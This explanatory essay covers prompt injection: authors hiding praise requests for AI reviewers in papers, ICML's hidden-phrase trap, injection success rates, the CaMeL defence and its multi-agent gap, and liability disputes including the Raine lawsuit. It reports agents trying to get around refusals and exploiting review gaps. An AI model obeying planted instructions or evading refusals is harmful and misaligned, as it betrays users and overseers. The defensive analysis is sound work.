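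However, the controls available to customers do not always work. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, the AI agent of the software company Atlassian, that leaked data despite an organisation's restrictions on web search. Måløy wrote that customers could not fully fix the Word flaw themselves. In such cases, a contract that made customers responsible for limiting permissions would be unfair if it also made them bear the loss. The law on providers' liability has only begun to address who should bear such losses.

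## Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

A scientific paper normally has known authors who have agreed to the rules of the journal or conference they send it to, whereas an invoice can come from an impostor. The journal or conference asks other researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers upload it to a chatbot and ask for a review, often against the rules. In 2025 journalists found that some authors had hidden instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to praise the work. A year later the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid its own instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to.

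### The manuscripts

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained instructions hidden in white or tiny text. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 papers with hidden instructions by searching the same preprint archive for typical phrases. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three outlined the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. This search would miss instructions worded differently, so 18 is a minimum. Lin found none in four other preprint archives or in published papers.

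*Nature* also counted 18 preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. It suggested the practice may have started with an Nvidia researcher's social media post recommending it to authors who were getting harsh AI-written reviews.

Nobody knows how many real reviews the hidden text changed. In Lin's test it had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism, but Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) describes a simulation of medical peer review with three AI systems. In some conditions, hidden instructions raised the share of papers recommended for acceptance from zero to nearly all. The attack probably works best on reviewers who ask an AI for a review in one line and paste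 in the answer.

By November 2026, a biomechanics journal had published a paper containing hidden instructions. Taylor & Francis retracted it for breaching its editorial policies, as Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported. According to Tomorrow's Publisher, the authors confirmed that they had put the hidden text into a revised version of the manuscript before publication. Taylor & Francis investigated after a marketing professor raised the matter in public.

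Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research papers, needed only Google Scholar and the search function in a PDF reader to find a similar instruction in another preprint. A journal could run the same search on every submission, though authors who expected it could word their instructions differently.

### A trap for lazy reviewers?

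The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST called the hidden text "inappropriate" and said the paper, which ICML had accepted for its 2025 conference, would be withdrawn. A professor at Waseda University in Japan told Nikkei Asia that the text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, another author compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens if everyone follows the rules.

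The defence has some force, because many conferences did ban AI reviews and authors had little protection against them. But a hidden request for praise rewards the author instead of punishing the reviewer. If it works, the reviewer gets away with breaking the rules and the paper gains an advantage over those of honest authors. Lin adds that a real trap would use a neutral instruction that exposed the use of AI without helping the author.

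The plaintiff who hid instructions in Connecticut court filings made a similar excuse. According to Techdirt, he said he was auditing the court's AI systems. He too had asked for output that favoured him.

In July 2025, ICML's *Publication Ethics* called hidden text intended to obtain a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use AI. It compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers are not supposed to accept one. It accepted hidden prompts that only detect reviewers' use of AI.

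That year, ICML found a "handful" of cases among papers it had already accepted. It did not reject the papers because the conference was about a week away and their authors had probably booked their travel. Instead, it contacted the authors and reported them to its board.

The rules for 2026 are much stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors from inserting text intended to manipulate language models, and an author who does so can have every paper they have submitted rejected. This applies even if some co-authors did not know about the text, which gives researchers a good reason to check what their colleagues submit. The author who made the hot-sauce analogy, for example, had not consulted any co-authors. ICML also keeps a list of people who break its ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.

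### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had nearly 18,000 reviewers. It offered two reviewing policies. One prohibited any use of language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The organisers assigned the stricter policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either was fine.

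*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced their policy on LLM use. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file and pasted the model's answer into the review form would submit the phrases too.

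This is an indirect prompt injection that exploits the same weakness as the authors' requests for praise, but it instructs the model to include two odd phrases instead. The phrases don't change the model's verdict on the paper, and they benefit neither the paper's authors nor their competitors.

### The risk of accusing an innocent reviewer

ICML did not use ordinary AI-text detectors, which judge whether writing sounds like a machine's. The organisers based their method on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which points out that such detectors would repeatedly cast suspicion on people who naturally write that way. The flagged reviews were about 1% of the total, which implies roughly 80,000 reviews, so a detector that wrongly flagged even 0.5% of them would also produce about 400 false accusations.

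With random phrases, the chance of a false match depends on the organisers' random choice, so they don't have to make assumptions about how people write. From 170,000 phrases they can form about 14.4 billion pairs. Suppose a human review happens to contain ten phrases from the list, and therefore 45 of the possible pairs. The chance that it contains the pair chosen for that paper is

45 ÷ 14.4 billion ≈ 1 in 320 million.

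Even if all 80,000 reviews were like this, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be about 1 in 4,000. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the reviews under the no-AI policy. False matches are much more likely when the list of phrases is short. One of Rao and colleagues' simpler designs had only 1,200 possible opening phrases, so a human review that used one of them would have a 1 in 1,200 chance of a false match.

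A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it. Together these checks make a false accusation very unlikely. They don't establish how much of a review the model wrote. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews, which they did not need to do because the policy banned all use.

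### Penalties, and how many reviewers got away

The organisers found and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people that broke the no-AI policy. They removed 51 reviewers from the conference because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

The heaviest penalty fell on reciprocal reviewers, who have to review other people's papers because they have submitted their own. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of these reviewers had broken the policy. The other 108 reviewers who broke it had no submission that ICML could reject on this ground. An ICML paper can represent months of a researcher's work, far more than the few hours saved by having a chatbot write a review.

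The method still missed many people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of reviewers under the no-AI policy admitted using a language model in an anonymous survey after the conference. The paper's figures on reviewers' preferences imply that the policy covered at most about 11,600 people. If the survey's rate held for all of them, about 2,600 broke the policy and ICML caught 19% of those who did. The share caught would be higher if the policy covered fewer people, and lower if some respondents hid their use.

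Agarwal and colleagues had expected to miss some reviewers who used chatbots. The technique was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and reviewers could evade it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the chatbot's answer. Models also did not always follow the hidden instruction, although most did more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline. A reviewer who only asked a chatbot to explain a difficult passage would probably leave no trace.

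The prohibition seems to have had some effect. Under the more permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers reported using a language model, four times the rate under the ban. Part of that gap arose because reviewers who wanted to use AI could choose the permissive policy. Even under that policy, 36.5% admitted to a use that it explicitly disallowed. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers often broke the rules because of their workload or because they were unsure what was allowed. A heavier penalty does little to prevent violations caused by that uncertainty.

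### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden prompts in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of careless AI reviews. Shah was giving his own impression of researchers' views, and the harm Auer worries about is also hard to measure.

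Hidden text can also lead reviewers to reject honest papers. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made the hidden text visible, and he initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. He changed his mind after seeing hidden text in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers tell reviewers who contact them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who doesn't ask may still reject an honest paper. A conference could reduce this risk by telling all its reviewers in advance that it hides text in papers. This would warn some reviewers who cheat, though ICML's trap caught hundreds even after it became public.

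One can also question whether the rule was worth enforcing so harshly. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies and found almost no difference in the results, with 27.0% of papers accepted under one policy and 26.5% under the other. But both policies forbade reviewers to let AI judge a paper, so the experiment does not show that fully AI-written reviews are harmless. Authors may also care about more than the outcome. For 29.4% of the main-track papers, they had asked for reviewers who used no AI.

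The trap may stop working, because it depends on models following instructions inside documents, a flaw that AI companies are trying to fix. If models reliably ignored such instructions, the ones hidden by dishonest authors would fail, but ICML could no longer catch its reviewers this way.

### Suppliers and job applicants

ICML made its own rules and did not need the AI providers' terms of service to enforce them. It could do this because it knew who the participants were, they had agreed to the rules beforehand, it controlled something they wanted, and it had a way to find breaches. Other organisations that receive documents from outsiders meet these conditions to different degrees.

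| Who breaks the rule | Identity known? | Agreed beforehand? | Main penalty | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML author | Yes | Yes | Losing all their submissions | Search the paper for hidden text |
| ICML reviewer | Yes | Yes | Losing their own submissions | Look for the random phrases |
| Supplier | Usually | If the contract has such a clause | Losing the customer | Search incoming files |
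| Job applicant | Usually | If the application form has such a rule | Losing the application | Search incoming CVs |
| Anonymous attacker | No | No | None under a contract | A search may find the text but not its author |

A supplier is in much the same position as an ICML author, so a customer could copy the rule on co-authors and make the supplier contractually responsible for hidden instructions in any file it sends, whichever employee wrote them. The customer would not have to prove who in the company knew about them, and the supplier would have a reason to check its files. Like ICML's rule, this could punish people who had done nothing wrong, so a first breach might justify a smaller penalty than ending the contract.

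Job applicants are harder to deter. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls hidden instructions in manuscripts "an obvious extension" of those in CVs. An employer knows the applicant's name and can reject the application, but a weak applicant was likely to be rejected anyway. Suppose hidden text would raise a weak applicant's chance of an interview from 5% to 30% if nobody noticed it. If the employer catches it with probability p, the applicant's chance is (1 − p) × 30%, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds 83%. For a strong applicant whose chance would rise from 25% to 30%, catching it 17% of the time is enough. An employer that wants to deter weak applicants needs either very reliable scanning or a further penalty, such as refusing their later applications.

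ICML knew the name of everyone it punished, so its results don't show whether the threat of punishment would deter an anonymous attacker who emails a company a document containing hidden instructions.

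## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived model can do

The threat of punishment won't deter an attacker nobody can find, so the provider has to make the attacker's document harmless. It can train the model to ignore instructions in documents. It can also assume that this training will sometimes fail, and build the product so that a deceived model can do little damage. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a well-known design of the second kind, in 2025.

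### Ranking instructions by source

Tool output has the lowest rank in OpenAI's chain of command, and a file that an assistant opens counts as tool output. The model should treat the file's text as information and ignore any instructions in it. When it opens the doctored invoice, it should read the amounts and leave the other suppliers' contracts alone.

Providers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. A programmer may ask an agent to install a program by following its installation guide. The agent then has to carry out the installation steps but ignore a line telling it to upload the programmer's passwords. The steps and that line come from the same file and have the same rank, so the model has to judge which the user would have wanted.

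Training has improved this judgement a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its products, so that it could then train the products to resist them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's internal tests, up from 96.23%. It also withstood 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. These tests used GPT-Red, so they mostly measure resistance to the kind of attacker that Astra was trained against.

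### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents through emails, web pages and files. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, reported on one of these competitions. Gray Swan turned about 1,800 of the attacks into a benchmark, choosing ones that worked on several models.

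Anthropic reports that single attack attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15. For Claude Opus 5, the three figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. OpenAI reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and enabled different safeguards, so the gap between Fable and Astra is only approximate.

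Testing a new model only against old attacks makes it look more secure than it is. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that researchers defeated many published defences of this kind by designing attacks around each one. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. Some runs included probes, which inspect a tool's output for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

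| Version of Shade | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Against the stronger version, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios, so an attacker who could keep trying lost very little. Anthropic regards this test as much harsher than reality, because Shade had practised on the same scenarios and a real attacker who tried 200 times would risk detection. That is fair for attacks on a live target, but an attacker can also practise on a private subscription, as anyone could have done with Copilot before EchoLeak.

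In the harsher test, Anthropic's cyber filter sent about 64% of requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The filter was meant to stop users from misusing the product, but it had made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

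Progress has been fastest where an agent operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, which safeguards reduced to 57.1%. In September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 such scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, although the tests may not have been identical. These results are still changing as new models are released. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reported, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Fable 5.1's successor in November.

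### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", starts from the assumption that a model reading hostile text may obey it. The design extends an idea of Simon Willison's from 2023, which was to divide an assistant between two models so that the one that reads outside text has no power to act. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together:

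1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It does not see any emails, files or web pages. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as a date or an address, the interpreter hands the text to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer, which goes into another variable.
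4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the rules for that tool. A rule is a small function that looks at the requested action, the values in it and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

The tags are necessary because separating the two models doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data a plan uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in the office chat and send him the time of a meeting. The plan has three steps: read the chat, extract Bob's address and send the message. Someone who posts a false address in the chat can't add a fourth step but can change where the message goes. A rule against sending messages to addresses found in the chat would prevent that.

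Nikolaou and colleagues arrange the possible sources in order of trust, from fixed text in the plan, through the user's own words and the output of outside tools, to answers from the reading model. A computed value gets the least trusted tag among its inputs. If a plan adds a figure the user typed to one the reading model took from an invoice, the sum is as suspect as the invoice. One of their sample rules is

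send money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted),

so the assistant may make a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source.

### The supplier's invoice under CaMeL

In the earlier example, an employee asked an assistant to check the total of an invoice that contained a hidden instruction to email out other suppliers' contracts. Under CaMeL, the planning model receives only the employee's request. Its program opens the file, has the reading model extract the line items and the stated total, adds up the items and shows the employee whether the figures match. The hidden text reaches the reading model, which may well try to follow it. But that model can't open the shared drive or send email, and the program has no step that does either, so the theft fails even without a rule in the interpreter to block it.

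Rules matter once the employee asks for more, such as checking the invoice and paying it. The plan then has to include a payment, and hidden text could supply a different account number. The sample rule would block the payment because the account number came from the invoice.

A rule this strict would also block every legitimate invoice, since suppliers normally print their account numbers on them. The plan could instead take the number from the employer's supplier records, but the amount would still come from the invoice, so the employee would have to type it in.

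| What the attacker wants | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers' contracts | Fails | The plan has no step that opens or sends them |
| Payment to a different account | Blocked by the rule | The account number carries the invoice's tag |
| A wrong total reported as correct | Can succeed | The reading model supplies the figures |
| The employee phones a false "accounts department" | Can succeed if the answer includes text from the invoice | CaMeL restricts tool calls, not what people believe |

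The total can be wrong even though ordinary code does the arithmetic, because the code adds whatever numbers the reading model gives it. A false number can also change which steps the program takes. If the program approves an invoice whenever the figures match, an attacker who makes them appear to match gets the invoice approved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but can't create a new one. An employer would therefore be wise to assume that an outsider might trigger any branch of a plan.

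### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel accounts, with hostile instructions planted in some of the data. An assistant completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, the assistant also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

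According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: removing tools that a task doesn't need, marking untrusted text so that the model notices its source, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Repeating the request adds very little overhead, but many attacks still succeed. When *CapLite* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with small language models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) succeeded.

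Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL against attacks on teams of agents, using an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The researchers had switched off all the rules, so the fixed plans alone accounted for this drop.

Some of the lost tasks probably can't be recovered. A user who asks an assistant to do whatever is on a colleague's emailed to-do list wants the email to determine the actions, and CaMeL is designed to prevent that. Other tasks are lost because it is difficult to write a complete plan without seeing the data, and better models should lose fewer of these. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a version of CaMeL for teams of agents, they found that more capable models tended to lose fewer tasks.

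### What CaMeL guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. If u is the user's request and e is the description of the tools and other trusted information, the plan is

P = f(u, e).

The text of a document is not an input to f, so no wording in it can change P. The assistant can make only the tool calls that P contains, and each call must also satisfy the rules. Both limits hold by design, like the guarantee from a parameterised query.

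The guarantee also depends on several assumptions, including that u contains only the user's own words. If the employee copies the invoice into the chat box instead of attaching it, the planning model reads the hidden text as part of the request, and the guarantee no longer holds. A product could reduce this risk by treating long pasted passages as files.

The rules also have to be right. Someone has to write them and decide which sources to trust, and the interpreter will enforce them even if they are wrong. If an employer trusts everything from a supplier's email address, that includes messages from an attacker who has broken into the account.

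A product may let users approve actions that a rule has refused, in which case security depends heavily on how carefully they check. Suppose a clerk sees 240 such requests a year, one of which is an attack, and approves 95% of them without checking. The attack then has at least a 95% chance of getting through. The design still works as intended, but the guarantee has become a failure rate that depends on how often the clerk checks.

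Every route by which data can leave the system also has to pass through the interpreter. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image address in Copilot's answer rather than through an obvious tool for sending data. CaMeL would stop such an attack only if its engineers treated displaying an answer as an action with its own rules, or stopped the program from loading images automatically.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, which appears when agents delegate work to each other. In their demonstration, a user asked to have a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three ran CaMeL, but an instruction planted in the database still made the third agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

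The coordinating agent had put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user. As a result, text that the first two agents had correctly handled as untrusted reached the third agent's planning model as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that, under a mild assumption, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this flaw if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

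Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as the telephone network separated control signals from voice. This reduced the attack success rate on their benchmark from 0.2% to 0.0%. The small improvement matters because the remaining attacks had exploited a design flaw that an attacker who knew about it could have used deliberately.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

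CaMeL fits the position that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set out in December 2025. Writing for the centre, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete cure and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and misuses that authority on the person's behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary program with this flaw. He argues that they can't fix a language model in the same way, so they should assume that attackers will sometimes confuse it and plan for the worst its tools could then do. If an organisation can't accept that risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

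The most practical part of the advice came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier has no right to read other suppliers' contracts, so an assistant should lose access to those contracts while it reads the supplier's invoice.

This approach is simpler than CaMeL but blunter, because an assistant that read one email from a stranger would have only the stranger's privileges for the rest of the task. CaMeL restricts only the model that reads the email, while the plan keeps running with the user's privileges.

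David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to succeed. He cites SQL injection as a warning of what happens without such precautions. Those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and became rare only after many data leaks had led to safer defaults.

The model makers' results since then have weakened his case in one respect. On a benchmark of attacks that had worked on several models, only 0.1% of attempts succeeded, which few people in 2025 would have expected. But the improved Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios with the probes on, which is a good reason to keep limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Low failure rates and limited powers also work well together, since the limits matter only when the training fails.

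### Newer designs

CaMeL checks its rules while the plan is running, so it may work for an hour before it reaches a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their system converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take. A model checker, a tool engineers use to verify hardware and software, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the problem and tries to repair the plan.

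This also allows rules about a whole task. For example, a company's security team could require approval before the assistant disconnects an important computer, or forbid it to finish with an incident ticket still open. The ordinary version of CaMeL has no natural way to express the second rule because it checks one action at a time. However, the map includes some paths that could never occur in practice, so the checker may reject a safe plan. Rules that depend on particular values, such as who may read a certain file, still can't be checked until the program runs.

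Other designs write new limits for each request. Progent, one of the systems that *CapLite* compares with CaMeL, has a model write a policy from the user's request, checks every tool call against it and updates it as the task proceeds. The employer does not have to write rules in advance, but the model can write a bad rule. *CapLite* is meant for agents that run on small models, and does not rely on the model to write its own security rules.

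### Limits in products people use

The measures that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their system cards are mostly less strict than CaMeL. Auto mode, the default in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, combines the injection probes, which examine inputs, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without these safeguards and none did in auto mode.

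The attacks in that test were developed against an older model, though, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode. The classifier is also a trained model that judges each action. Like CaMeL, it restricts what a deceived agent can do, but it has a measured failure rate and does not guarantee protection.

OpenAI's programming agent Codex confines ordinary commands to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. A second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, a procedure OpenAI calls Auto-review. The sandbox is the kind of limit David C recommends, but the exceptions depend on a model's judgement.

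OpenAI also tested how agents respond to a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, usually by trying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it took advantage of gaps in a badly configured review system. Astra made no such attempts. The result also matters for injection, though this test involved none, because a hijacked agent will find any such gaps.

OpenAI also gives the agent a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, for instance before a purchase. In difficult simulated office tasks, the policy cut Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). These tasks were full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use or measure resistance to injection.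 The results suggest that a good written policy mainly helps a model that would otherwise be careless.

The most restrictive settings remove an ability. For example, preventing Copilot from reading external emails protects against every attack that arrives in those emails, including attacks nobody has thought of.

### The same rule in software and in a contract

An employer might decide that its assistant must never send money to an account number that comes from an incoming document. It could put this rule in its staff handbook, the assistant's written instructions or CaMeL's interpreter.

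The rule in the handbook binds employees but not someone who doctors an invoice, and an employee who overlooks a changed account number breaks it without meaning to. The employer will probably find out after the money is gone.

The rule can prevent the payment when it is given to the model as an instruction, and a well-trained model will follow it nearly every time. But the model reads the instruction and the invoice as one sequence of text, so it may follow the attacker's words instead of the employer's. OpenAI's confirmation policy has the same weakness. Although it is part of the product, like a contractual prohibition it works only if the party it addresses complies.

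The interpreter blocks the payment regardless of either model's output. The employer doesn't have to know who wrote the invoice, prove intent or show a loss, and it doesn't matter which country the attacker is in. In the deterrence inequality, the chance of punishment can be zero because the attacker's expected gain from this payment is also zero.

Software enforces rules reliably but without judgement. The interpreter will block an urgent payment to a new supplier even if everyone involved knows it is genuine. It also can't enforce a rule such as "use customer data only for legitimate business purposes", because a tag records where a value came from but not why somebody wants it. A contract can include words like "reasonable" and "intentionally", which a court can apply to situations that nobody foresaw. A judge may also read a badly drafted clause in light of its purpose, whereas any attacker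 can exploit a badly written software rule until someone corrects it.

Technical prevention can also help enforce the contract. A refused payment leaves a record of which file supplied the account number, so the employer learns at once which supplier to question and has evidence for a claim under the supply contract. Without that record, the employer might never discover the attack.

A contract can also require the software. Given the 2026 test results, a provider would be rash to promise business customers that no hidden instruction will ever deceive its model. It could much more safely promise that the assistant will never send money to an account number taken from an uploaded file, because its engineers can build and check that limit. A customer could also check it by uploading a doctored invoice, but the contract would have to expressly allow this, since providers' usual terms allow such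 testing only with their permission.

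## Who bears the loss: the Raine lawsuit and European product liability

Safeguards sometimes fail, and providers' terms promise users little about security, so courts and legislatures decide who pays for the harm. In the Raine lawsuit in California, OpenAI has argued that a user who got past its safeguards was at fault, partly because he broke its terms. A new European product liability law makes that argument harder for providers to use, but it covers few of the losses that a poisoned business document is likely to cause.

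### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and that OpenAI did not make it safe enough.

In its November filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*, the company said he had broken its terms by getting around protective measures. It also pointed to an FAQ page that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers without checking them. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI cited its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and said he had had suicidal thoughts before he began using it. OpenAI added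 that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying to shift the blame to a teenager who had used ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work. Both sides agree that the teenager got past some of the safeguards. OpenAI treats this as a breach by the user, while the family treats it as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

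No court seems to have ruled on the terms-of-use defence by early December 2026.

### Blame after the event

It is hard to see how OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards could have prevented this death. Losing an account or owing damages would mean little to a person in crisis, who may never have read the terms. By contrast, the threat of losing their own submissions probably changed how some ICML reviewers behaved. In the Raine case, OpenAI is using its clause only to assign blame afterwards, which it can do even if nobody read the clause.

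OpenAI could use the breach to argue that the user, not the product, caused the harm. In California, misuse normally excuses a manufacturer only if it was so unusual that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. The ban, which also appears in OpenAI's education terms, weakens this argument, because a company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards evidently expects some of them to try. OpenAI could answer that it foresaw such attempts in general but not what happened in this case. It could also argue that ChatGPT is not a product. If it won that point, the case would fall outside product liability, and the family would be left with claims such as negligence.

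The breach might also reduce what OpenAI has to pay. California juries can divide responsibility by percentage, so a company found 70% responsible may owe only part of the damages. But breaking a contract is not the same as being careless, and a jury may give the terms little weight when a distressed 16-year-old broke them.

The liability cap in OpenAI's terms is probably the weakest part of the contract in a case like this. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. The parents are also claiming for their own loss, and courts generally refuse to enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence. If the Raines cancelled the contract, OpenAI could still cite its warnings as evidence of what their son had been told, but it could no longer rely on the terms as an agreement.

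### The lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, particularly to parents. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

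The states do not seem to address the terms-of-use defence directly, but it would be a weak answer to their main charge, that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was. A user's breach of the terms would not make false safety claims true. The states also allege that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. If so, OpenAI would find it harder to call a bypass unforeseeable, and the states could cite that weakness as evidence that the safety claims were false.

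The states also object to AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI cannot answer such a claim by citing a ban on bypassing safeguards if the user did not bypass any.

Private lawsuits give OpenAI more opportunity to blame the user. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation and advocacy group, accused OpenAI of negligence in October and announced three new lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that many of the group's earlier cases are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California. A ruling there on OpenAI's terms would also matter to the Raines.

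### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people for certain kinds of harm from defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that go on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs products that went on the market earlier.

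The new directive expressly defines software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists online software services and AI systems among the products the directive covers, and *EU* (DataGuidance, 2024) notes that an AI system's developer counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

The starting date may cause disputes because providers keep changing their products. A product goes on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, so a provider could argue that an assistant launched in 2024 is still covered by the old law. An injured user could answer that replacing the underlying model creates a new product.

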